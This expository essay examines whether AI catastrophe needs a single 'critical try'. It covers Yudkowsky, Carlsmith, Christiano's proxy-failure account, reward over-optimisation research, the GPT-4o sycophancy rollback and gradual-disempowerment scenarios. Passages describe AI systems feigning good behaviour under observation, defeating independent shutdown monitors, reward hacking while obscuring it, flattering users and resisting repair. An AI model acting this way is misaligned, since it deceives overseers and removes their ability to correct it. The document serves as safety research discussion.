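# Gradual AI catastrophe and the idea of a single critical try

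## What a critical try is and what gradual accounts deny

AI alignment is research that aims to make AI systems, including systems more capable than any person, act as people intend. In most branches of engineering, people make designs reliable partly by learning from failures. After a bridge collapses, for example, an inquiry finds the cause and engineers avoid it in the next bridge. Some alignment researchers argue that this method won't work for sufficiently powerful AI, because the first serious failure would kill everyone or take away all human control over the future, leaving nobody able to use the lesson. They call the point where this becomes true the "first critical try". Other researchers expect an AI catastrophe, if one comes, to happen slowly, as companies, governments and private people hand more and more work and authority to AI systems. In this account, each handover looks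 sensible and no single day determines the outcome.

People have used "critical try" to mean several different things, and how far the idea conflicts with gradual accounts of AI catastrophe depends on the meaning.

### Yudkowsky's claim

The best-known advocate of the idea is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, will kill everyone. He traced practically all of the danger to one of these reasons, which is that developers must get alignment right on their first try at running a system at a "dangerous" level of intelligence, where a misaligned system kills everybody on Earth. His examples include a system that could design self-building molecular machinery and pay an unwitting person to mix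 the ingredients, and one that could break into enough computers to build a more intelligent successor on them.

He grants that developers can gather many kinds of information from systems below that level, whose failures they survive, but above it they can no longer revise their methods after a bad enough error. He does not call the problem insoluble in principle. If humanity could jump back four years every time an AGI destroyed the world, he thinks a hundred years of such retries would show which ideas worked. He also does not think developers can just decline to make the try, because several others would reach the dangerous level within about two years of the leading developer.

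Much of the list concerns what changes between the safe level and the dangerous one. Nobody can train a system by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards, so training has to happen in safe conditions and its results have to hold in dangerous ones. Some problems may not exist yet during training. A system can't behave well to fool its overseers until it is clever enough to think of doing so, and it has no real option of overpowering its makers until it is able to. Researchers can try to provoke such problems early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky allows that this would help if they foresaw all the late problems, reproduced them early, and found fixes that still worked against the real thing, but he doubts they would manage it.

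In a later online exchange he described the same step as a leap from a regime where people can observe a failure to one where the failure kills the observer. In his example, two dozen things change between the regimes. Twelve of them have earlier parallels that careful researchers notice, and researchers imagine another six and reproduce them on purpose. Nobody foresees the last six. Two thirds of the solutions that worked in the survivable regime hold up under those six surprises, but the other third fail and everyone dies.

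The numbers are only illustrative, and the ending follows only if every solution has to work. If the developers had arranged their safeguards so that any one of them could stop a disaster, for example with several independent monitors that could each trigger a shutdown, having two thirds of them work would be plenty. Such monitors might not stay independent, though, against a system clever enough to study them all. Another participant in the exchange doubted that two dozen changes would happen at once, since machine learning does not normally produce so many large jumps together.

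Yudkowsky's fullest statement, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026), compares aligning artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability, with operating space probes that engineers cannot walk over and fix. NASA built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio, so that people on Earth could repair some faults. In November 1982, NASA sent an update to spare the lander's ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so no later correction could reach the lander.

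### Four propositions in one phrase

Across these versions, the claim joins four propositions that a person could hold separately:

- There is an identifiable act, such as running a system above some level of ability, on which the outcome turns.
- If the act fails, nobody can reverse the failure.
- No earlier failure of the same kind teaches developers enough to prevent this one.
- Methods that developers have tested only in safe conditions must work in unsafe ones.

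Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepts that there is a first critical try, but objects that Yudkowsky moves from this to a different claim, that earlier experiments and failures teach nothing about alignment. Christiano expects them to teach a great deal. In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky rejects the stronger claim and argues instead about whether people learn enough. His main example is Mars Observer, a probe that NASA launched in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million. NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the relevant physics and had planned the mission for years, but it lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted.

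That example shows that a great deal of relevant experience can still fall short, but not how far short experience with today's AI systems will fall. Viking 1 was also custom-built for a new mission, yet it landed and worked for six years before the fatal update. The remaining disagreement is about how far short the experience with AI will fall. A Lawfare reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their case to a general audience, listed three questions that the book leaves open: what will happen before the first superhuman system, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would in fact win.

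A person can also accept that methods must carry over from safe to unsafe conditions but deny that this alone is alarming. Every crash test differs somewhat from a real crash, and carmakers rightly trust the results because the differences hardly matter. If AI is different, it is because the system may be working against its testers. Such a system has reason to behave well exactly where people can watch and stop it, so testers can learn little from its good behaviour there. Yudkowsky compares this to lending somebody ten dollars to test whether to trust them with a billion, which is a poor test because an intelligent thief can tell which sum is worth stealing. If developers could establish that a system was not plotting against them, the passage to dangerous levels of ability would be much less frightening, although ordinary mistakes could still do harm there.

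It is also doubtful that a critical try would be an identifiable act. If "first try" means the first general AI system, it has arguably already happened, since current systems are fairly general and have not disempowered humanity. If it means the last system anyone builds before people lose control, "last try" would be a better name, because many systems will have come before it. This objection rules out the idea that alignment begins with a single untested launch, but it remains possible that humanity will not recover from one of the many launches.

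### How broad the idea is

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith began his analysis of the phrase "critical try" with a definition that makes it seem almost trivial. Any action that rests on an assumption is a critical try with respect to that assumption if its being false would lead to a failure one considers critical. For example, someone who sips from a newly bought bottle of water is making a critical try about whether it contains deadly poison. If it does, the drinker can't learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this because the water is so unlikely to be poisoned.

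The word "first" is also less special than it sounds. Someone who never wants an upset stomach from bottled water needs the first bottle to be safe, but only because they need every bottle to be safe. This requirement gets harder to meet as the number of tries grows. If each of *n* independent tries fails with probability *p*, the chance that none fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so with a one per cent chance of failure on each try, the chance of getting through a hundred tries is about 37 per cent.

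Carlsmith's supervolcano example applies the same point to the whole species. Researchers plan a small, novel science experiment near a supervolcano. In some sense they are making a critical try about whether it will set off an eruption that ends humanity, and by definition nobody would learn from that failure. If all the evidence indicates that the experiment is harmless, they may reasonably go ahead. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted the first atomic bomb test as the first human-made existential risk, because some people at the time feared that it would ignite the atmosphere. He noted that physicists now know this to be impossible, but it was still a risk given what people knew when they had to decide. He argued that we cannot approach existential risks by trial and error.

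Two of Carlsmith's points are more optimistic. People learn from failures that fall short of catastrophe, and they might, for instance, catch an AI system attempting to take over and study how it came to try. They also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, generally by working first in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough to justify confidence. Carlsmith thinks the core of the worry about AI is the suspicion that no such settings exist, and he insists that this is separate from the claim that a critical try exists.

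Almost any act is a critical try about something under such a broad definition, so identifying one is little evidence of danger. The argument has to be about how likely the assumption is to be false and how much people can find out before everything depends on it.

Carlsmith later uses a narrower definition, tying the phrase to the first time AI systems could disempower all humans if they tried. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, a reader also proposed a narrower one, reserving the term for cases where trying is itself likely to prevent further attempts. The reader gave the example of an approaching asteroid. If people can send a rocket, watch the result and send another, they face a deadline, and the number of tries depends on how fast they work. If their only defence is a shield close to the Earth, using it is a critical try, because they discover whether it works when the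 asteroid hits it. The distinction matters for slow catastrophes, where it is easy to confuse running out of time with making a fatal move.

### What gradual accounts deny

Gradual failure means a permanent loss of human influence through many steps, none of which looks decisive when people take it. Accounts of how AI might cause it draw on three components. Proxies are measurable quantities that people use in place of what they care about, such as reported crime in place of crime. Christiano has described a future in which AI systems keep improving the measured results while the underlying goal is lost. Delegation means giving tasks and decisions to AI systems, with or without human review. According to the gradual disempowerment thesis, people could lose their influence through enough delegation, without any AI seizing power. Lost oversight is the decline of people's ability to notice that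 something has gone wrong and reverse it.

In gradual accounts, no identifiable act is the critical try. A bank that lets a model approve small loans is not risking humanity's survival, and if the results are bad, it can bring back its loan officers. The same is true of the next bank. As more banks do this, bringing the officers back eventually stops being practical, but no single bank's decision causes that change.

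Gradual accounts still have to claim that the catastrophe is irreversible. Bostrom's classification counts even a brutal ten-year tyranny as a disaster humanity can endure, because humanity can eventually recover. A period of bad automation that people later undo would belong in the same class.

Gradual accounts are harder to classify on the question of learning from failure. A slow process produces many earlier failures of the same kind, most of them small, so evidence need not be scarce. But people may not connect the failures, or those who do may find they would lose too much by acting on them. The change from safe to unsafe conditions is also gradual. A firm might test a system while its staff can still do the work themselves, and still rely on it years later when they no longer can. The safety method still has to work in conditions where nobody tested it, but no launch date marks the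 change.

This is a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's 2022 claim, with its threshold of dangerous intelligence, than to his 2026 essay, where he treats having only one try as a property of a whole project extended over time. In the essay, he calls it a fallacy of composition to argue that an undertaking allows many tries because many of its parts are survivable. France could lose a soldier or a skirmish in 1940 and fight on, but after losing the war it could not go back to 1929 and extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts, to cover the Ardennes forest through which the German army came.

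If a war can count as a single try, a decade of delegating to AI presumably can too. But such a try has no date, so the advice to "get it right the first time" is hard to follow because people can't tell which time it means. A project that people can steer as they go also differs from a probe already in flight, at least while the steering works. Viking 1 is the better analogy for gradual failure, because its engineers could make corrections for years, until one correction made further ones impossible.

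In 2002, Bostrom distinguished "bangs", in which a sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life, from "whimpers", in which an advanced "posthuman" civilisation arises and then evolves, gradually but irrevocably, until almost everything people value has gone. Whimpers correspond only loosely to gradual AI failure, since his main example was evolutionary competition wearing away human values over a long period, and he put badly programmed superintelligence in other categories. But he also observed that near-term choices might put civilisation on a track that leads inevitably to a whimper, and that the only feasible way to avoid one might be to stop the process before it starts.

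On that view, a catastrophe that unfolds slowly can still be decided early. Carlsmith similarly points out that people may not know when the first critical try is happening in a sudden takeover. The absence of a moment that looks decisive is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Either gradual failure contains no critical try, and people can correct course until accumulated losses take away their chance to do so, or it contains one that looks routine to the people making the decision.

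## Proxy optimisation: when the measure improves and the goal does not

Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like* gives one of the main gradual accounts of AI catastrophe. In Part I, measured results improve while the goals behind them are lost. This failure happens slowly and does not depend on any system seeking power. In Part II, AI systems seek influence for themselves, and the result is a sudden breakdown.

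### How the proxies come apart

Christiano begins by comparing two tasks that look alike: persuading Bob to vote for Alice, and helping Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. A campaigner can persuade Bob by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work. Trial and error won't work for helping him, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. The campaigner has to understand why the advice should lead to a good outcome.

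It is easier to raise the life satisfaction that people report than to help them live good lives, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their control over resources. Institutions already tend to pursue what is easier to measure. Machine learning strengthens this tendency because it works by trial and error, which lets engineers search through a huge number of possible actions for whatever raises a score. Human deliberation about the future gets no comparable boost, so Christiano expects it to have less and less influence.

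People will try to harness this power by choosing proxies for what they care about. One of his examples is law enforcement that aims to reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security. At first, the easiest way to do this may be to prevent crime. Eventually, law enforcement gets these results by hiding police failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens, and the figures can keep improving throughout.

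In another case, investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and sometimes try to use the profits to change the world, but they end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have had an effect. It is harder for these investors to check what they are told than for a mayor who doubts the crime figures. The mayor can walk around the city and talk to people, but someone paying for distant projects may know them only through the advisers' reports.

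In Christiano's account, people at first notice the problems, improve the proxies and ban particular abuses. If a police system suppresses complaints, for example, a city can commission an independent survey, and if the system starts coaching respondents, the city can forbid that. But as the arrangement gets more complicated, unaided human reasoning can no longer find the next fix. People then have to search for fixes by trial and error too, which requires a score that separates good fixes from bad ones. They might count the scandals that inspectors uncover, but that number falls both when conduct improves and when misconduct becomes harder to find.

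In the last step, millions of systems pursuing simple goals together work against large attempts at repair, even if they don't conspire. A reform that lowers profits scores badly with every system built to raise them, and each of those systems will look for ways around it. A country that really slows down will fall behind others economically and militarily, and the systems are also optimising for the appearance of prosperity.

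Christiano remarks that there may be no discrete point at which most people agree that things have gone badly wrong. Many would vaguely sense a problem, and there might be populist pushes for reform, mostly poorly aimed. Educated people would disagree in good faith, since everyone would be getting richer for a while and the loss of control would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. This claim is about what people would recognise and does not settle whether they could still recover.

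### The over-optimisation curve

Researchers have measured the first half of this story on a small scale. Developers commonly train chatbots on human preferences. People can't judge every answer, so developers ask them to compare some pairs, train a second model (a "reward model") to predict which answer a person would prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to score well with the reward model. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement.

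Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when developers optimise heavily against such a proxy in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model, with six billion parameters, in place of humans. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised against those. Since they could look up the large model's score for any answer, they could track both the "true" reward and the proxy.

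The simplest method they tested was best-of-*n* selection, in which the chatbot writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. As *n* grows, the chosen answers move further from what the chatbot would normally write. Gao and colleagues measured this movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which for best-of-*n* equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that the true reward follows

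R(d) = d(a − b·d)

where *a* sets how fast the reward rises at first and *b* sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. They chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with a run up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself instead of choosing among its answers, the formula was d(a − b·log d).

An invented case with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1 shows what the curve implies. Assume for simplicity that the proxy score equals *d*. (In the experiments it eventually grew roughly in proportion to *d*, although no simple formula fitted it well.)

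| d | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5, and by *d* = 10 all the improvement is gone. These numbers were chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, since a best-of-*n* system would have to choose among about 200 billion answers to reach *d* = 5.

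An observer who sees only the proxy can't tell that the true reward peaks at *d* = 5, because the score keeps rising from 4 to 5 to 6. Even somebody who could occasionally check the true reward would have trouble finding the peak, because the curve is almost flat there. By the time the loss is obvious, perhaps at *d* = 8, the true reward has fallen more than a third below its maximum. So Christiano's "discrete point" can be missing even when nobody is foolish or deceived. But passing the peak is not a critical try, because an operator who kept the earlier version can go back to it. The step is irreversible only if something else prevents that.

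An imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward peak and then fall. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for high scores would partly select for lucky errors. The true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, longer answers might be better among ordinary answers, so the reward model learns to score length highly and keeps doing so when extra length no longer helps. The number of complaints about the police could fail as a measure in the same way. It may track bad policing well enough until somebody starts discouraging people from complaining.

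Some results are encouraging. Larger reward models and more comparison data gave better true scores, and a chatbot five times the size did not over-optimise more. Gao and colleagues also derived, but did not test, what should happen if developers periodically collect fresh judgements and train a new reward model. On their assumptions, *k* rounds add b·d·log k to the final reward, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from 50 to 100.

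The experiment left out two things that matter a great deal in Christiano's story. The chatbots weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may no longer hold once systems can. The experiment also could not measure any gap between people's judgements and what they want, because a model supplied the judgements.

### What later work found

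*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The researchers also tried an obvious fix, correcting for answer length, but it did not reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

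A proxy that does better on a fixed set of examples can still do worse when a model is optimised against it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes work on reward models that reason before they give a score. These models beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, once developers optimised a chatbot against them. The survey also reports that repeated retraining with new human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time, broadly as Gao and colleagues had predicted.

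*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a formula for how much human judgement it takes to support a given amount of optimisation. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the allowed KL divergence from the starting policy, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*. Developers who let *K* grow faster than log *M* risk over-optimising, and those who keep *K* lower give up some of the possible improvement.

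They tested the part of the law about data using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. For their smallest proxy, the predicted curve accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best true reward. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, but a straight line in *M* accounted for only 57.1 per cent. If the bare formula held exactly, doubling the gain that a thousand comparisons allow would take a trillion comparisons (a thousand to the fourth power). They have not yet tested the law with human preferences, but if it carries over, collecting more human judgements can make proxies safer, though only very slowly. Developers can increase optimisation by buying more computing power, which is generally easier than finding more people to make careful comparisons.

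### When maximising a proxy does harm

People often use proxies with good results, so a gap between measure and goal can't be enough to cause disaster. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth asks what else is needed. He starts from a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the world has several features, such as happiness and beauty. More of each is better, but resources are limited. True utility depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some.

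In this model, maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, someone could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on a measured feature and raise the proxy further. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. This may improve research at first, but eventually the department publishes many variations of one paper, because originality and significance don't count towards the total.

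Whether this does harm depends on how much the omitted features matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition called Compactness, which requires that the feasible states at or above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, nobody can keep trading one feature for another forever without running out of resources or falling below that level. Neth finds the condition too weak because it guarantees harm only if some omitted feature can fall far enough, and perhaps none can. Neth also finds it too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, even though a proxy can still do harm when utility has one.

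He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every best achievable state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome, though it might still improve on the present. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. In that case, people who keep maximising the proxy eventually end up worse off than if they had done nothing.

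Neth's numerical example shows the difference. Let *x* be happiness and *y* beauty, let true utility be x + y, and let the resource limit be 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with neither feature below zero. The best achievable state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who measures and maximises only happiness ends up with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. This lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25 if the world started at 3 and 3, but raises it slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if the world started at 2 and 2. A society therefore has more to lose when it already has a lot of what its measures omit. Minimal Balance holds for both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only for the better one.

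Christiano's police case seems to satisfy Actual Balance. A city where nobody dares to complain is probably worse than most cities today, however few complaints it records. But the theorem covers only the long run, with no estimate of speed, and it assumes that optimisation reaches the proxy's maximum. A police department with a modest budget and a crime target may never get close. Neth thinks using proxies might be fine if people don't optimise too hard. He expects this to be harder to rely on with AI, because developers optimise heavily in training and may deploy one system across the world. He also cites 2025 research on "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Language models did this on coding and problem-solving tasks and obscured that they were doing it.

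Neth also considers repairs. People can change the proxy whenever it starts to fail, as Christiano expects them to do for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that this can lead to the best achievable state, but only if people can measure every feature and how much it matters, and then they would hardly need proxies. They could instead stop optimising when things start to get worse and then look for a better proxy, which only requires knowing whether true utility is going up or down. Neth warns that even this can be hard to know, because the damage may come late and other causes, such as a natural disaster, may produce the same decline.

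### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI went through the whole cycle of choosing a proxy, over-optimising it and repairing the result within a few days. It began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

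OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. In this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also made other changes, including to memory and the freshness of the data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

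OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and in a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A few expert testers did report that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impression and the favourable results, and it launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

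Users complained almost at once that the model had become overly obsequious, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on Tuesday, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

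The repair worked because anyone could recognise the flattery by reading it, OpenAI still had the old version and could restore it without asking anyone else, and no important institution had come to depend on the new one. Users in the position of Christiano's investors, who read cheerful reports about projects they never visited, would have seen much less to complain about. A milder update might also have escaped notice. Users reacted to a sudden change over a weekend, and it isn't clear that they would have reacted to the same change spread over two years.

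One detail does resemble the later steps of Christiano's story. OpenAI trained the model partly on whether users liked its answers, then checked the result partly by asking whether users liked the model, so the check had the same weakness as the training. The problem was noticed before launch as an impression that nobody could put into numbers, and OpenAI gave the numbers more weight. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch because of such impressions even when the trial results look good, and it has added tests for sycophancy to its approval process. The tests are an improved proxy, and the commitment lets people overrule proxies. That commitment may be hard to keep when the favourable number is revenue and the company's rivals have already launched.

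### Three objections and the replies

In *Critiquing “What failure looks like”*, a post from the end of the 2010s, the pseudonymous writer Grue_Slinky made three objections to Part I but did not claim that any was decisive.

One of Grue_Slinky's arguments drew on the history of the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to solve a large class of optimisation problems, which the mathematician George Dantzig invented in the late 1940s. Dantzig later used it to plan his own diet, and the computer's solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next solution had 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly. Grue_Slinky thought that people normally apply a new tool too widely, quickly see where it fails and stop, usually without much harm.

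Readers replied that Dantzig's computer only gave advice, which he could reject, whereas the systems in Part I act with some autonomy and make subtler mistakes. Another reader thought that Part I applies only once AI is responsible for most of the economy, perhaps more than 90 per cent of it, which has no historical precedent. The GPT-4o episode falls somewhere between Dantzig's diet and the systems in Part I. As with the diet, an absurd result led to a complaint and a correction, but this time the result reached a very large number of people before anyone corrected it.

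Grue_Slinky also argued that a gradual failure should show up early, yet companies were already using a good deal of machine learning without any clear sign of it. One reply was that AI still had very little economic effect, and that worries about unfair algorithms were already an example, since nobody can directly measure fairness. Another reply cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that social media algorithms built to maximise clicks had learned to make users more extreme because extreme users are more predictable. It also cited Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, as saying that the company had changed this some time before.

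This objection is weaker now than it was then. The over-optimisation experiments and the GPT-4o update are what the early steps of Part I would look like. But they don't support the later steps, in which people can no longer repair the proxies or the systems hinder repairs. If LeCun was right about Facebook, people there also noticed a bad proxy and changed it.

The remaining objection was that Part I singles out one weakness of machine learning without saying why. At the time, deep learning also needed huge datasets and was poor at working out causes, and one could tell a frightening story about each weakness. The main reply was that deep learning would probably overcome the others as it improved, while measurement was the weakness most likely to last. The person who replied still expected AI systems to learn to do what people mean instead of what they measure.

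There is good reason to treat measurement differently, because its failures can be harder to notice. A shortage of data or a poor grasp of causes limits what a system can do, so the system tends to fail visibly. When the measure is wrong, a more capable system gets a higher score, which people may mistake for success. The objection still has some force, because these weaknesses overlap. Aouad and colleagues' result suggests that the quality of a proxy depends on how much preference data people supply, so a measurement problem is partly a data problem.

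In the replies, readers also disagreed about how bad the outcome would be. One imagined that people in the world of Part I would lead great lives and still have love and justice, but would have hardly any control over the long-term future. When he described this to about six other people interested in AI safety, none shared his impression, and they expected everyday life to be worse than it is now. In the discussion under Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020), Donald Hobson expected most easily measured goals to end in disaster if a system optimised them hard enough, because he saw no sharp line between a law enforcement system that cuts crime through education or by reducing lead pollution and one that does it by rewiring people's brains.

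Other critics focus on the last step, where repair fails. YouTube first recommended videos to maximise clicks and later changed its system to learn from viewers' feedback, and the change doesn't seem to have been especially hard. These critics ask why people couldn't keep making such corrections if AI systems do not seek power. Fossil fuels suggest that correction can be hard even without power-seeking. Their harms are well known, but they remain hard to give up because so much of the economy runs on them.

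## Delegation: how people could lose influence without a takeover

An economy that runs on fossil fuels still needs people to drill the wells, drive the lorries and buy the goods. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) concludes that if AI removed that need, people could permanently lose their say over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. This argument starts from who does the work, whereas Christiano's account of proxies starts from what institutions measure.

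If they are right, humanity could pass the test Yudkowsky describes and still lose its influence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), notes that things could go wrong earlier and faster, especially if people fail to align superintelligence on the first try. But he considers gradual disempowerment a major part of the problem even if humanity survives those dangers, and he knows of no good solution.

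### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments currently serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, through acts such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems can't function without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both forms of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
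4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make failures in the others worse.
6. If several of them drift together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument depends on implicit control, which people have because rulers and companies need their work and cooperation. Unlike explicit control, such as voting out a government or boycotting a product, it doesn't require a deliberate decision. A ruler who wants to jail every critic needs police officers who will arrest them and clerks who will do the paperwork. A company needs workers who are fed, housed and able to read. Rulers and companies therefore have to look after people to some extent, whether or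 not anyone forces them to. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

Voting also depends partly on implicit control. A government that ignores an election risks strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refuse orders, but only while it needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines replaced all of them, the government would need some other reason to respect the result.

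Automation doesn't by itself take control away from people. A dishwasher does work that people used to do, but its owner still decides what it washes. Losing implicit control is dangerous only if explicit control is not enough on its own, or if it weakens too. Most critics of the thesis focus on this point.

### Economy, culture and state

Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of GDP at about 60 per cent. Since most income comes from work, companies mostly have to make what working people want to buy. If AI systems did most of the work more cheaply, wages would shrink, and companies would increasingly produce for whoever still had money, including other automated companies.

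People could lose out in two ways. In relative disempowerment, their share of influence falls, although they may be getting richer. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer reliably get what they need to live. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60 of them. The economy then grows to 1,000 units, but labour's share drops to 10 per cent. Workers now receive 100 units, so they are two thirds better off, but they direct only a tenth of the spending. If automated industry also bid up the prices of food, land and energy tenfold, those 100 units would buy only a sixth as much of these things as 60 units did before. People would certainly notice that loss, but they might mistake the earlier stage, when their incomes were rising, for prosperity.

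The cultural mechanism concerns which ideas survive. Until now, every idea, custom and ideology has needed people to pass it on, so those that left their followers unable to work or feed themselves tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write most of the articles, songs and arguments, and keep many people company, ideas can spread even if they are ruinous for people, because the systems don't need food to keep producing them.

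Kulveit and colleagues compare states funded by AI with countries that live on oil revenue. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' work has a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, while one that can sell oil needs them less and can more easily ignore them. Taxes on AI companies might put any government in that position. Meanwhile, politicians might ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is, until the people ruled mainly in name.

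Oil does not always have this effect. Norway has a lot of oil and is a democracy, but it was already one when it found the oil. This suggests that institutions built while a government still needs its citizens can outlast that need, at least for some decades. But even the richest oil state has needed human soldiers and police, so the comparison may understate the effect of full automation.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to protect people from another shifts the burden. If wages disappeared, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. They might rely on public opinion to keep the state honest, but AI systems would be producing much of what the public read. In *Position*, the conference version of the argument, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues call the possible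 result an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence.

### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how this could happen through business decisions that all look reasonable. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines competing technology firms selling "management assistant" software, which analyzes a company's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind.

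The most automated companies, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, start trading mostly with one another. Together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that no longer needs anything from other companies. One of them develops software that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

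Goods become cheap and plentiful. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators can no longer trace their payments. Nobody can win an antitrust case against the companies, because that requires showing that consumers are worse off, and consumers are doing very well. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended, and too closely tied to basic needs, for anyone to stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

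No one in this story clearly should have acted differently. A manager who refuses the software loses business to one who buys it, and a worker who takes the retirement package gets a good deal. Critch also changes the details to see whether the ending changes, but everyone still dies. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries use looser rules to attract the companies and grow rich. Stricter countries then relax their rules or become insignificant.

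Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. On this view, repairing or closing one company would achieve little unless people also reduced the competitive pressure on all companies.

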